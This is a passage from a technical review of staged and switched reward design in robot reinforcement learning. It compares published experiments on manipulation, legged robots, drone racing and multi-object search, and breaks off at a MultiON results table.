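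Gu, Chaplot and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-skill Mobile Manipulation for Object Rearrangement*, addressed this by changing both the manipulation skills and the navigation skill. They let the robot move its base while picking, placing or opening, so that it could correct a poor starting position. The earlier navigation reward measured progress towards a single point on the floor, although the robot could often start the next skill from many places. Their reward measures progress towards the nearest part of a region, such as the accessible floor within two metres of the object, and includes a penalty for collisions.

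The table shows average success over the three household tasks. The first column gives results for room layouts like those the robot had trained in, with objects in new positions. The second gives results when the layout was also new.

| Method | Familiar layouts | New layout |
|---|---|---|
| One policy for the whole task | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Fixed base, point goal | 57.4% | 31.1% |
| Moving base, point goal | 64.9% | 36.2% |
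| Moving base, point goal, collision penalty | 67.9% | 49.2% |
| Moving base, region goal, collision penalty | 71.2% | 55.0% |

Most of the improvement from the new navigation reward in the unfamiliar layout came from the collision penalty, which alone raised success from 36.2 to 49.2 per cent. The region goal accounted for the remaining 5.8 points.

Gu and colleagues also tried training the fixed-base skills from the wider range of starting positions. Success at picking up an object in the tidying task fell from 95 to 45 per cent, because the arm could not reach the object from many of these positions. A wider range of starting states helps only if the next policy can handle them.

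The single policy almost never succeeded, even though its reward combined the rewards for the individual skills. For long tasks like these, the benefit of splitting can therefore far outweigh the harm from imperfect hand-offs. The tests were run in simulation, where a perfect planner supplied the order of the skills. Grasping was also simplified, so that an object within 15 cm snapped to the gripper.

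### Preparing for the next goal

More recent work aims to improve the hand-off by giving the policy information about later goals. *A tale of two goals* (Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud, 2026) considers an agent that follows a series of intermediate goals, such as positions in a maze. If the agent learns only to reach its current goal as fast as possible, it may arrive in a state from which the next goal is hard or impossible to reach.

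They compare two ways of looking ahead. One policy observes the current goal and the final goal. The other observes the next two goals and acts as if the second were the last. Both use the same learning algorithm. The agent earns 1 for each goal it reaches, and its value estimates include rewards from later goals, so reaching a goal in a state that makes later goals harder to reach lowers the expected return. Waiting just short of a goal earns nothing, so including later goals in the return gives the agent no reason to stall.

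The table gives final success rates, averaged over 50 training runs. An expert planner supplied the intermediate goals.

| Task | Final goal only | Current goal only | Next two goals | Current and final goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a car through a hallway | 86% | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Moving a ball through a maze | 2% | 98% | 100% | 94% |
| Moving a cart with a balanced pole | 93% | 99% | 99% | 78% |
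| Walking with a humanoid body | 0% | 0% | 46% | 0% |

The car moves at a constant speed and gets stuck if it hits a wall. An agent that is given only its current goal has no information about the direction of its next turn, so it may reach the goal too late to make the turn. The humanoid may reach its first goal with such a wide step that it loses its balance.

In the maze and on the cart, the agent that saw only the current goal usually succeeded but moved inefficiently. In the maze, reaching a goal ended the task, so this agent had learned to arrive at full speed. It bounced off the walls at turns and needed 510 steps on average, compared with 335 for the agent that saw two goals. On the cart, reaching a goal did not end the episode and the agent had to stay there with the pole upright, so the agent that saw only the current goal slowed down before every intermediate goal as if it had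 to stop. Training episodes that end at the checkpoint can thus make the agent reach the hand-off too fast, while episodes that continue at the same goal can make it arrive too slowly.

An agent that observes the final goal can in principle prepare for the whole sequence, but it learned more slowly than the agent that saw two goals, needing about 125,000 steps to master the hallway compared with 63,000. Serris and colleagues found that value estimates became less accurate as the second goal moved further away, probably because little information about distant rewards had reached the earlier states. Two goals were enough in these tasks, but a task in which an early choice affects a much later stage could require more.

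### What reward machines repair

A reward machine is another way to use the structure of a staged task, with or without separate policies. It is a small automaton that records the current stage, which makes the switched reward well defined.

The machine can also prevent the subtraction error in progress rewards. *Reward Machines* defines the reward for a move using the reward function of the machine's state before that move. If each function computes progress from the robot's old and new positions, both distances are to A on the crossing step and to B on the next step.

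For a level reward, this order delays the drop by one step. In the worked example, crossing to A now earns 0 instead of −10. At a discount factor of 0.99, crossing is worth −43.4 and waiting is worth −50, so crossing is better. At 0.98, crossing is worth −41.8 and waiting is worth −25, so the robot still stalls even though the machine records the stage correctly.

The reward machine can help if the robot stalls from inexperience. After each step, the program can calculate what reward the same movement would have earned in every other stage and add these results to the training data. An agent that reaches the office before fetching the coffee it must deliver can thus learn how to get there once it has the coffee. This method, called counterfactual experiences for reward machines, needs an algorithm that can learn from actions its current policy would not have chosen, which excludes PPO.

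*Reward Machines* compares this method with options, using one option for each transition between machine states. In one test, HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, had to run back and forth between two points for a reward of 1,000 per lap. It completed about nine laps per episode with a single policy and counterfactual experiences, and about six with options. The single policy had learned to brake before each turning point, whereas the options kept the runner at full speed until it got there, so it overshot.

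In a second test, the runner had to pass several points in one direction, so arriving fast was an advantage. The options did best, reaching the end in fewer than 90 steps. The single policy with counterfactual experiences reached the end in 120 steps in some runs but was unreliable. Each result is an average over 20 runs.

In *Goal Modelling for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Leung, Shen and colleagues report that their method, which uses one policy to choose goals and another to reach them, learned faster than a reward-machine method when goal positions varied. Their low-level policy received the target's coordinates but the reward-machine agent did not, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of splitting the task between two policies.

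### Shaping over the machine's states

*Reward Machines* also describes how to calculate a potential from the machine. The program treats the machine as a small task in which every transition takes one step, and computes the value of each state. In the coffee example, delivery earns a reward of 1, and stepping on a decoration ends the episode with no reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, the machine's state is worth 0.9 before the agent has the coffee and 1 afterwards.

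The method uses minus these values as the potential. Waiting then earns an extra 0.09 before the agent has the coffee and 0.1 afterwards, while picking up the coffee earns nothing extra. Breaking a decoration earns an extra 0.9 or 1, because the potential rises to 0 when the episode ends. The best policy stays the same, as with any potential-based shaping, but the individual rewards can mislead an agent that has just started learning. If the potential were the values themselves, picking up the coffee would still earn nothing extra, but waiting without the coffee would lose 0.09 and breaking a decoration without it would lose 0.9.

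In the experiments, this shaping helped single-policy methods in grid worlds but did not help in tasks with continuous states. It works only for reward machines that give fixed numbers as rewards, so it cannot correct a reward based on distance.

The designer still has to choose the stages, write the labelling function that detects each event, set the size of the rewards, and check where each transition leads. If a transition with a bonus is part of a cycle in the machine, the agent can collect the bonus repeatedly. HalfCheetah's lap task uses such a cycle on purpose, but on the track it would lead the agent to keep looping to increase its return.

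## Controlled experiments on robot manipulation

Once an agent finishes a stage, the reward for that stage can stop, continue at the full amount, or fade over many episodes. Several teams have compared these options on robot arms, but most of their experiments change more than one thing at a time.

### Four points in a fixed order

The experiment most like the track appears in *Collaborative Loco-Manipulation for Pick-and-Place Tasks with Dynamic Reward Curriculum*, by Tianxu An, Flavio De Vincenti and colleagues at ETH Zurich. A simulated robot has to move its gripper to four points, one after another. Each point is a stage, and all four stages require the same skill.

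An and colleagues compared their own reward with two versions of a method that Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024 for a legged robot that picks objects up from the ground. In Liu's method, a program works out which stage the robot is in and activates the rewards for that stage. The two versions treat the reward for a finished stage differently:

- The minimum version sets it to its lowest value.
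- The maximum version sets it to its highest value.

With the minimum version, the policy never got past the first point. An and colleagues say it stalled because the robot had already learned to earn the first reward and gained nothing at first by moving on. As in the earlier example with positive rewards, a robot that passes the first point gives up a high reward for a low one, and even if it moves perfectly, it ends up earning barely more than before.

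With the maximum version, the robot keeps the reward it has already earned when it passes a checkpoint, so it has no reason to stall. Training still got stuck at the third stage for about 3,000 iterations. An and colleagues attribute this to the large rewards for finished stages, which made the small initial rewards for the fourth stage hard to detect. For example, if three finished stages each give a reward of 1 per step, their discounted total is 300 at a discount factor of 0.99, and a 1 per cent error in the critic's estimate amounts to 3. Moving slightly closer to the fourth point, which raises the reward from 0.10 to 0.12 per step, adds only 2 to the total.

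These two versions differ only in how they treat finished stages, so the comparison is unusually clean. It suggests that a drop in reward at the checkpoint can be enough to keep training from getting past the first stage, and that removing the drop does not guarantee fast learning. However, the comparison covers a single simulated task, and An and colleagues do not state how many training runs they made. Their own method succeeded more often and completed the task faster than either version, but it differs from them in several ways.

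### Weights that change between episodes

An and colleagues designed their method for a longer task, in which a four-legged robot with one arm walks to a box, grasps a handle, lifts the box, carries it to a goal, lowers it and lets go. Two robots can also do this together with a larger box. The task has seven stages, numbered 0 to 6, each with its own rewards. Without this structure, the robots tended to find shortcuts such as kicking the box to the goal.

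The total reward adds up the rewards r₁, r₂ and so on from all stages, each with a weight ρ:

r = fixed terms + ρ₁r₁ + ρ₂r₂ + …

The fixed terms cover general aims such as avoiding collisions. After each episode, the program looks at the stage in which the episode ended and changes the weights:

- for the rewards of that stage: new ρ = the smaller of K · ρ and μ
- for all other stage rewards: new ρ = the larger of ρ / K and μ_min

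K is a number above 1 that sets how fast the weights change, μ is the highest weight allowed for that reward, and μ_min is a small minimum above zero. If K were 1.1, seven consecutive episodes ending in the same stage would nearly double that stage's weights and nearly halve the others, unless they hit their limits. Once a robot has completed stage 6 in five consecutive episodes, the weights stay fixed.

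The weights stay fixed during an episode and shift the emphasis only in later ones, so passing a checkpoint does not replace one reward function with another. The method therefore lies between a target switch and a reward that changes from one training phase to the next. Because the weights have a floor, the robot also receives a little reward for later stages before it has mastered the earlier ones, so it can learn to move towards the goal while still lifting the box.

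The weights matter because the lifting reward grows with the height of the box, while the lowering reward grows as the box comes down. Both have a maximum weight of 100. If both weights were at that maximum, lowering the box by 10 cm would reduce the lifting reward by 10 and increase the lowering reward by 10, so the robot would have no reason to put the box down. When episodes keep ending with the box held over the goal, the rule raises the weight for lowering and reduces the weight for lifting, so putting the box down starts to increase the total reward.

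An and colleagues describe the opposite problem later in training. Once two robots had learned to place the box, they tended to forget how to lift it, and more episodes ended in stage 2. The rule then raised the weight for lifting again.

### Avoiding the goal

In stage 4, the box has arrived at the goal but the robots still hold it. This stage was a bottleneck for pairs of robots, which had just learned to lift the box and now had to coordinate to lower it. PPO rarely tried this movement, so at first reaching stage 4 led to no further reward. An and colleagues write that training may then favour avoiding stage 4 and repeatedly collecting the rewards for approaching it. In the training run they describe, the share of episodes ending in stage 3 rose between iterations 2,800 and 3,800. They credit their rule with getting the robots past this point by raising the weights for stage 3.

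The published formula only partly supports this explanation. One of the two rewards for transport depends on the box's distance from the goal and is highest at the goal itself. The other depends on the speed v at which the box approaches:

r = 1 − e^(−2v)

If v is in metres per second, the reward per step is 0.63 for approaching at 0.5 and -1.72 for retreating at the same speed. Without discounting, the penalty for retreating a metre exceeds the reward for approaching a metre, whatever the two speeds. The robots therefore cannot gain reward overall by carrying the box back and forth. Waiting just short of the goal also gives slightly less reward than waiting at it.

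Under this formula, a robot has little incentive within a single episode to avoid the goal. The problem more likely comes from how the policy and the critic learn while the weights change. The rise in episodes ending in stage 3 could also mean that the robots were trying to reach the goal and failing. An and colleagues did not run a test that could distinguish between these explanations.

### Comparison with other methods

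An and colleagues also tested three earlier methods on the single-robot task. Liu's method, like An and colleagues' method, uses one policy. Bendikas and colleagues train a series of policies, each of which must carry out all the stages up to its own, and use only the last one in the finished robot. Erskine and Lehnert train a separate policy for each stage using the next stage's critic. The table gives averages over 500 simulated trials per method.

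| Method | Success | Time to complete the task |
|---|---|---|
| Changing weights (An and colleagues) | 93.6% | 10.8 s |
| Liu and colleagues | 0% | – |
| Bendikas and colleagues | 91.2% | 13.3 s |
| Erskine and Lehnert | 52.8% | 16.0 s |
| Changing weights, two robots | 90.3% | 10.8 s |

Liu's method stalled at stage 4, so it never delivered the box. This comparison is the most informative about the reward, since both methods train a single policy for the whole task. The outcome also agrees with the four-point result, where the maximum version had trouble with a new stage after finishing several.

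An and colleagues' method and Bendikas and colleagues' method differed in success by only 12 trials out of 500, which could be due to chance. The difference in speed is clearer. An and colleagues observed that Bendikas's robots held the box out to one side, which made them less stable while walking. The lifting policy had learned this posture without any information about the later walk.

In Erskine and Lehnert's method, the first policy learned to keep the robot's body close to the box, ready to grasp, and this position made it harder for a later policy to learn to lift. The methods also differ in their critics and in how long each policy trains, so the result does not show that separate policies are worse in general. The 500 trials measure how reliably the trained policies work, but not how much the results would vary if the team repeated the training, and An and colleagues do not give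 the number of runs.

The hardware trials, run on ANYmal robots, tested only the new method. One robot succeeded in 8 of 9 trials. Two robots succeeded in their first 3 trials, but in 3 more they carried the box to the goal and stopped before putting it down. The motion-capture system tracking the box had lost its signal, so the reward did not cause these stalls.

An and colleagues first trained a teacher policy with exact information from the simulator, then trained a student policy to imitate it from noisy measurements. The student, which ran on the real robots, did not receive the stage as an input and had to infer it from its observations. As a result, if the box fell far from the goal late in the task, the student could recognise the situation and start again, whereas the stage rules did not let the teacher return to stage 0.

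### Rewards that pay finished stages in full

The maximum version follows a convention common in manipulation tasks before 2025, when rewards often kept giving credit for finished stages so that reaching a new stage raised the total. Lee, Devin and colleagues (2021) used such a reward in *Beyond Pick-and-Place* to train a simulated arm to stack blocks of unusual shapes. Each of the five stages has a score between 0 and 1, and the active stage is the most advanced one with a score above 0.1. The reward is the active stage's score plus 1 for each earlier stage, all divided by 5.

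| Active stage | What raises the score | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp | Moving the gripper to the object and closing it | 0 to 0.20 |
| Lift | Raising the object, up to a height of 10 cm | 0.22 to 0.40 |
| Hover | Bringing the object to a point 4 cm above the other block | 0.42 to 0.60 |
| Stack | Having the object in place (all or nothing) | 0.80 |
| Leave | Moving the gripper away above the stack | 0.82 to 1 |

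Even an arm with a perfect score in one stage earns at least 0.02 more reward per step by entering the next, so it never earns more by waiting. The threshold of 0.1 creates this gap. If the object falls off the stack, the arm immediately loses the rewards for both stacking and leaving.

Mu and colleagues reprint the code for a reward from the ManiSkill2 benchmark that explicitly deals with the drop in reward at a checkpoint. A robot has to open a cabinet door. Until the door is open far enough, the robot earns up to 1.5 per step for how fast the door is opening. After that, the robot should stop the door, so a penalty for movement replaces this reward.

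Without a correction, a robot pulling the door at the best speed would lose 1.5 in reward per step by finishing the stage. The program therefore adds 3.5 once the door is open. According to a comment in the code, 1.5 of this smooths the transition and the remaining 2 rewards the new stage. The robot receives another 1 when the door is nearly still. The total reward is never higher than −1.5, so a robot whose episode ends on success would have no reason to delay success.

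Such rewards take a lot of work to design. According to Mu and colleagues, this one has more than 20 settings and over 100 lines of code, and its designers spent more than a month on it. Their own method, DrS, needs only a short test for each checkpoint, such as whether the gripper is holding the handle, and learns the rest of the reward from successful and failed attempts.

### Learned rewards that rise from stage to stage

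DrS pays the number of the current stage plus a learned score that is too small to make the stages overlap. Mu and colleagues learned a reward on one set of objects, then used it to train new agents on objects that it had not seen. They tested this on three groups of tasks:

| Task | Objects used to learn the reward | New objects |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up and placing an object | 74 | about 1,600 |
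| Turning on a tap | 10 | 50 |
| Opening a cabinet door | 4 | 6 |

Over five training runs per reward, agents with the learned rewards did better on all three groups than agents that received only the stage number. On the first two groups, they did about as well as agents with hand-written rewards. Mu and colleagues removed single-door cabinets from the third group because a robot could open them by kicking the side of the door.

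Mu and colleagues also tested the design of the reward, using only pick-and-place tasks. In one test, they replaced the stage number and current score with the sum of the scores from every stage, and agents trained with this reward did much worse. The sum does not guarantee that the reward rises at a checkpoint, which could explain the result. However, it also includes scores from classifiers trained for other stages, which may be misleading in the current one. The test changes both things at once, so it does not show how much of the harm comes from possible drops in reward at checkpoints.

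Mu and colleagues also varied the number of stages. The original task has three: grasp the object, bring it to the goal, and keep everything still. With two stages, new agents still learned, but more slowly. Keeping a separate stage for staying still worked slightly better than keeping one for grasping. With only one stage, the agents failed to learn the task on new objects.

The one-stage reward worked about as well as the full method while Mu and colleagues were learning it on the original objects. It failed only when they used it to train new agents from scratch. A single classifier has to cover the whole task, from the first approach to the final position, and it apparently gave the new agents too little guidance. This differs from getting stuck before a second stage, since a one-stage task has no target switch.

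The exact position of the checkpoint mattered much less. The agents learned about equally well whether an object counted as placed within 2.5, 5 or 10 cm of the goal. With DrS, the next stage gives a higher reward wherever the checkpoint lies, so a tighter checkpoint gives the agent no extra reason to stay outside it.

These experiments used a low discount factor of 0.8. A reward ten steps away counts for only about 11 per cent of its full value, so an agent would be very likely to stall if the reward dropped at a checkpoint and recovered slowly. DrS avoids this problem because an agent gets a higher reward as soon as it enters the next stage.

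DrS and Lee's stacking reward show that rewarding finished stages does not always cause the slow learning that An and colleagues found. The studies differ in their tasks, learning algorithms and reward sizes, so they do not show why the results differ. A direct test would keep the task, the algorithm and all other rewards the same, and vary only the reward for finished stages.

### Hard and soft switching

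A designer can also replace a sudden change of reward with a gradual one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with a Stage Incentive Mechanism of Dense Reward*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2020) compared the two on a simulated six-joint arm that has to reach a randomly placed ball. They used two rewards, both including the distance to the ball. The posture reward also penalises pointing the arm in the wrong direction, and the stride reward penalises large joint movements.

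With a hard switch, the arm receives the posture reward until it is within 0.5 of the ball, in the simulator's units of distance, and the stride reward from there on. With a soft switch, it receives a mixture throughout:

r = (1 − d) · stride reward + d · posture reward

Here d is the distance to the ball, capped at 1. Peng and colleagues trained agents on each reward with two algorithms, SAC and DDPG, then tested them in 500 random trials.

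| Reward | Success with SAC | Success with DDPG | Average steps, SAC | Average steps, DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posture only | 89.2% | 90.4% | 10 | 11 |
| Stride only | 90.8% | 88.6% | 12 | 11 |
| Hard switch | 93.2% | 93.8% | 10 | 8 |
| Soft switch | 97.0% | 99.6% | 7 | 5 |

The soft switch did best with both algorithms, and its training settled earlier. With the hard switch, the rewards during SAC training fluctuated a good deal, which Peng and colleagues attribute partly to the abrupt change. The effect was less obvious with DDPG.

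However, the target is the same ball before and after the change, so this is not a target switch. The change in reward is also small compared with the extra 20 earned for success. The direction penalty is at most 0.25 per step, and the movement penalty is 0.05 if every joint turns at 1 radian per second. The arm therefore gains nothing by stopping at the boundary, and even the hard switch led to higher success than either reward alone.

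The soft switch also applies both penalties at almost every distance, whereas the hard switch applies only one at a time. The improvement could therefore come from combining the penalties as much as from the smooth transition. Mixing them only in a narrow band around the boundary would have been a better test of smoothing. For a real target switch, the designer would also have to check that the mixture gives the agent a reason to keep moving, because an agent can still get stuck when it loses reward gradually.

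### Removing one reward term at a time

Shi, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FlowDPG*, tested a staged reward on a real task with eight stages. Two robot arms take a wireless earphone case from a tray, open it, insert the right and left earphones, close it and put it down. The policy first learns to imitate human demonstrations, and a critic then adjusts its movements towards those with a higher estimated value.

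The reward combines a progress reward for the increase in estimated progress since the last decision, a fixed stage bonus whenever the program detects a later stage than before, and a final reward for success. A separate network estimates the stage and the progress from camera images. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which the robots completed every stage up to a given point.

| Reward | Case open | Right earphone in | Left earphone in | Case put down |
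|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 96% | 96% | 92% | 92% |
| No progress reward | 96% | 88% | 84% | 80% |
| No stage bonus | 96% | 88% | 80% | 76% |
| Final reward only | 80% | 72% | 64% | 60% |

Shi and colleagues explain that, without the stage bonus, the critic does not assign a much higher value to finishing a stage than to hovering near its end. Stalling is not the best policy under a progress reward, but the last bit of progress may be worth very little. The bonus makes the difference in value larger and easier for the critic to learn.

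However, they do not report how often the robots hovered. Success also fell about as much without the stage bonus as without the progress reward, so the figures are not evidence of a special problem at the end of each stage. All the percentages are consistent with a single round of 25 episodes per reward, the number in the team's main comparison. If so, the full reward succeeded 23 times, compared with 19 without the bonus and 20 without the progress reward. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The drop to 15 successes with only the final reward is more convincing.

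The policy trained with only a final reward often skipped the earphones and put the case down. A closed case in the gripper looks much the same before the robots open it as after they fill and close it, and the final reward alone gave the critic little basis for telling the two situations apart. The policy achieved 60 per cent, slightly worse than the 64 per cent the robots achieved by imitation alone.

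*Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* provides similar evidence from simulation, with four training runs per reward. On two tasks, opening a window and pressing a button, final success fell when the team replaced the staged reward with one overall estimate of progress. Together with the slower learning under stage rewards alone, this suggests that agents benefit from both stage rewards and progress estimates.

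Both studies remove one part of the reward and keep the rest of the method, so they are better controlled than comparisons between complete methods. But neither tests a drop in reward at the checkpoint. FlowDPG's progress estimate covers the whole episode, so it does not reset to zero when a new stage begins.

FlowDPG's stage bonus could in principle lead robots to undo and redo a stage repeatedly to collect more reward. Undoing a stage subtracts the progress gained but not the bonus, so completing the stage again would earn the bonus a second time. Shi and colleagues do not report such behaviour. Training that keeps the policy close to successful examples may have prevented it.

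### Switching before the stage is complete

When the reward rises at every checkpoint, the agent has no reason to stall, but it does have an incentive to trigger the next stage too early. In *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, an agent that has finished k of the K stages earns between k/K and (k + 1)/K per step, depending on its progress in the current stage.

A program estimates the stage k from camera images. Because the gripper takes up little space in these images, the team added a separate check that lets the program leave the grasping stage only if the image shows a firm grip. In an ablation that removed only this check, the program could switch stages as soon as the gripper was close enough to the object, and the arm left with an empty gripper, as described earlier.

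In a three-stage task, for instance, an arm that has not yet grasped the object can earn at most one third per step. If the program wrongly counts being close to the object as a grasp, the arm earns at least one third and can earn up to two thirds by moving towards the destination without the object. It cannot complete the task this way, but learning to close the gripper properly would take time and bring no extra reward at that point.

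This ablation isolates the switching condition better than any of the other studies because it keeps the reward for each stage the same. It covered two simulated tasks, picking up and placing an object and pushing a coffee mug, with four training runs each. However, the finding applies to a checkpoint that is too easy to pass, not to a reward that falls when the agent passes it.

Detecting a grasp may have remained difficult even with the check. In two of three tasks from the ManiSkill benchmark, pulling and pushing a cube, the learned reward did about as well as a hand-written one, with success around 95 per cent for both. In the third, picking up a cube, success was 63 per cent with the learned reward and 96 per cent with the hand-written one, which had access to the simulation's exact state.

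Lee's stacking reward has a similar weakness in its published form. The formula for the hovering stage depends only on the distance between the object and a point above the other block, not on whether the arm is holding the object. An object within about 17 cm of that point scores above 0.1, even if it is lying on the floor of the basket, which is only 25 cm wide. Read literally, the formula would often skip the grasping and lifting stages. The example episode in the paper does begin with grasping, so either the objects started far apart or the program included a condition that the formula leaves out.

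DrS applies a stricter test, counting an object as picked up only if both fingers touch it and exert force on it. This is easy to check in a simulator, but a real robot needs touch sensors or another way to detect the grip.

An early switch may do less lasting harm if the program can also switch back. In An and colleagues' task, some unstable grasps counted as complete, and the box often slipped when the robots tried to lift it. The program then returned the robots to stage 0. In the reported training run, the robots learned to retry the grasp after such failures and increasingly used grasps that held during the lift.

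## Evidence from navigation and racing

In navigation and racing, every stage needs the same skill, such as running to a point or flying through a gate, and only the target changes. These tasks can therefore show how switching targets affects an agent that doesn't also have to learn a new skill.

### A four-legged robot with two or five goals

The most useful comparison comes from PrepTurn, the method You et al. developed for their four-legged robot. They trained policies with PPO in simulation and tested them on rough ground, with turns of up to 180 degrees between goals.

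Both of their rewards use an error e that combines the distance d to the current goal with the heading error θ:

e = d + λθ / (1 + (d/σ)²)

The constant λ sets the weight of the heading, and σ sets the distance at which the heading starts to matter. Far from the goal, the heading barely affects the reward, so the robot gains little by lining up early and then approaching sideways.

The simple-progress reward for one control step, with N goals in the sequence, is:

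r = ((e before the step − e after it) / 3 m + goals reached in this step) / N

Both errors refer to the goal that was current before the step, so no difference spans a switch. The persistent-credit reward is the level reward with a memory described earlier. With k goals reached, it gives (k + ρ) / N per second, where the closeness score is:

ρ = 1 / (1 + (e/σ_g)²)

The constant σ_g sets how quickly ρ falls with the error. After the last goal, both rewards are 1 per second.

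Neither reward drops when the target switches, so neither encourages the robot to stall, but they differ in how much the robot loses by slowing down. If it spends an extra half second preparing a turn at the third goal, it finishes half a second later and loses 0.5 of the final reward, ignoring discounting. Simple progress doesn't offset this loss, because the robot covers the same distance. With persistent credit, the robot earns almost 0.6 per second while it slows down, so its net loss is only about 0.2.

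The table shows the results for five goals, averaged over three training runs per policy, each tested on the same 4,096 sequences. The time includes failed attempts, each counted as the full 24 seconds allowed.

| Policy | All goals reached | Falls | Time | Speed at the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrepTurn (persistent credit) | 99.43% | 0.49% | 6.65 s | 1.33 m/s |
| Simple progress | 96.50% | 3.47% | 6.69 s | 2.10 m/s |
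| Persistent credit, next goal hidden | 98.49% | 0.76% | 10.07 s | 0.72 m/s |
| Trained on single goals | 99.37% | 0.63% | 9.22 s | 0.09 m/s |
| Velocity commands from a fixed rule | 82.00% | 14.83% | 13.30 s | 0.99 m/s |

Simple progress made the robot faster but less reliable. Without the failed attempts, its average time would be about 6.1 seconds, compared with 6.6 for PrepTurn. You et al. suggest that rewarding immediate progress conflicts with preparing for the next turn, which fits the calculation above. The fall rate with simple progress varied a lot between the three training runs, so the size of the difference in fall rates is uncertain. With two goals, the fall rate was also higher with simple progress, at 2.29 per cent compared with 0.11 per cent for PrepTurn.

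### Stopping briefly at each goal

The single-goal policy learned from a reward for being at one target during the last seconds of an episode. In the test, the program gave it a new target whenever it reached the current one. The robot slowed almost to a stop at each target but then accelerated towards the next, so it did not stall. Successes and falls account for 100 per cent of this policy's episodes, so none ran out of time.

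The looser condition described earlier may partly explain why the robots did not stall. It lets an almost stationary robot, moving below 0.1 metres per second, pass without reaching the goal exactly. You et al. added it because strict limits left some robots stopped near a goal, while loose ones encouraged them to turn at high speed. The single-goal policy's average speed at the switch was just below the 0.1 threshold, so the condition may have triggered many of its switches. Without it, some of the brief stops could have become permanent, even though the reward did not drop.

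Hiding the next goal made the robot about 50 per cent slower, although the reward stayed the same. It was even slower than it was with the single-goal policy. Like the simulated car in the hallway, the robot could not prepare for a turn it had no information about.

The training sequence mattered more than the reward or the view ahead. Training began with short, straight routes, and the program widened the range of turns and distances when the robot reached more than 80 per cent of its goals. When You and colleagues started with the full range instead, success fell to nearly zero for both PrepTurn and the single-goal policy. The robots often fell or got stuck before getting near a goal. The same PrepTurn reward produced 99 per cent success with gradual training, so the failures came from poor exploration.

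You et al. also ran the policies on a real Unitree Go2 robot, with ten trials on each of four courses. PrepTurn's average times ranged from 5.85 to 6.82 seconds and the single-goal policy's from 7.12 to 7.72, and the robot never fell. These trials confirm that training on sequences helps, but they did not include the simple-progress policy, so they cannot show which reward is better on hardware.

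A wider checkpoint, with a tolerance of half a metre and no required heading, saved more time. Simulated robots cut corners and finished 14 to 21 per cent faster than with the strict condition. The real robot was faster with the wider checkpoint on three of the four courses.

### Drone racing

In drone racing, the target switches at every gate. Song, Steinweg and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Drone Racing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to minimise lap time, but a reward for lap time arrives only after a complete lap. They therefore rewarded progress along the straight line from the centre of the previous gate, g₁, to the centre of the next one, g₂:

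s(p) = (p − g₁) · (g₂ − g₁) / |g₂ − g₁|

r = s(current position) − s(previous position)

The function s gives the drone's distance along the line, in metres. If two gates are 20 m apart and the drone advances from 19 m to 19.8 m, it earns 0.8. Once the drone passes the gate, a new line begins and s restarts near 0, but the formula measures the drone's previous and current positions along the same line, which avoids the subtraction error described earlier.

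A drone that missed the gate and flew on would still increase s. Song and colleagues' penalty for a gate collision probably prevents this. The penalty is the square of the drone's distance from the gate's centre, measured in gate widths and capped at 20. It grows until the drone is more than four gate widths away, so it appears to cover drones that fly past the outside of the gate.

Early in training, most flights ended in a crash at a gate. Drones that always began at the starting line would rarely have reached the later gates, so the program started them between each gate and the next, all along the track. Later, it started them from states reached in earlier flights. This is the remedy suggested earlier for an agent that gets stuck because it has rarely passed the checkpoint, though Song and colleagues did not test how much it helped.

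On three simulated tracks with 7, 11 and 21 gates, the drone's lap times were within 5.2 per cent of those from a slow numerical optimisation used as a theoretical limit. The drone could not have come this close if it had waited at any gate.

Song and colleagues also varied how many upcoming gates the policy could observe. On a fixed track, lap times were almost the same, at 8.20 seconds with one visible gate, 8.14 with two and 8.16 with three. When the gates moved between flights, the drone crashed in 23.0 per cent of flights with one visible gate, 2.5 per cent with two and 2.3 per cent with three. An agent can learn what follows each gate on a fixed track, but when the gates move it needs to observe the next target in advance.

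### Swift and later racing drones

Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, used a simpler progress reward for their drone, Swift:

r = λ · (previous distance − current distance)

Both distances are to the centre of the next gate. The formula alone doesn't specify which gate is next on the step when the drone passes through one, so it doesn't rule out the subtraction error. With seven gates on a 75-metre lap, that error would reduce Swift's measured progress by about 11 metres per gate on average.

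Swift also earned a reward for pointing its camera at the next gate, which helped it estimate its position. This is a level reward, so it can drop at a switch if the new gate is out of view. The drop did not stop Swift from flying on. Swift also turned its camera toward the next gate later than human pilots did.

Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions and set the fastest time by half a second. It observed only the next gate, but it also received its own position on a track it had trained on, so it could learn where to fly after passing that gate.

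In *Mastering Diverse, Unknown, and Cluttered Tracks for Robust Vision-Based Drone Racing* (2025), Yu, Hu and colleagues trained a drone to race through unfamiliar courses with obstacles. They took most of their reward function from Swift, made small changes to the progress and camera terms, and let the policy observe the next two gates.

The main difficulty was that crashes ended training flights early and left the policy stuck in poor solutions. The drone could therefore fly through obstacles for a small penalty in the first phase of training, while a collision ended the flight in the second. The target still switched at every gate in both phases.

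Yu and colleagues also had to detect when the drone had passed a gate. They gave it only rough gate positions, which made a position-based check unreliable, so they trained a small network to recognise a crossing from the policy network's internal signals.

### MultiON: searching for several objects

Racing policies receive at least a rough estimate of their next target's position, but an agent in a search task has to find the target first. *MultiON* (Wani, Patel and colleagues, 2020) introduced a benchmark in which a simulated robot must find one, two or three objects in a given order. The objects are coloured cylinders in scanned buildings, with 2 to 20 metres of walking distance between consecutive goals.

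The robot can move forward, turn left, turn right or declare that it has found its current goal with an action called FOUND. A correct FOUND switches the target to the next object. A single wrong one ends the episode, as does the limit of 2,500 steps. The reward at each step is:

r = 3 for a correct FOUND + decrease in walking distance to the current goal − 0.01

The robot doesn't move when it calls FOUND, so a correct call earns 2.99 as long as the program measures both distances to the old goal. Waiting beside an object earns −0.01 per step. Stalling is therefore never the best policy under this reward, but guessing can be, because a wrong FOUND has no penalty of its own and a lost robot gives up only the future reward it could expect.

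Success means the robot found all its goals, while progress is the fraction of goals it found. A robot that finds two of three goals scores 67 per cent for progress but zero for success. The table compares four of the agents, which differ in the map available to them.

| Agent | Success, 1 goal | Success, 2 goals | Success, 3 goals | Progress, 3 goals |
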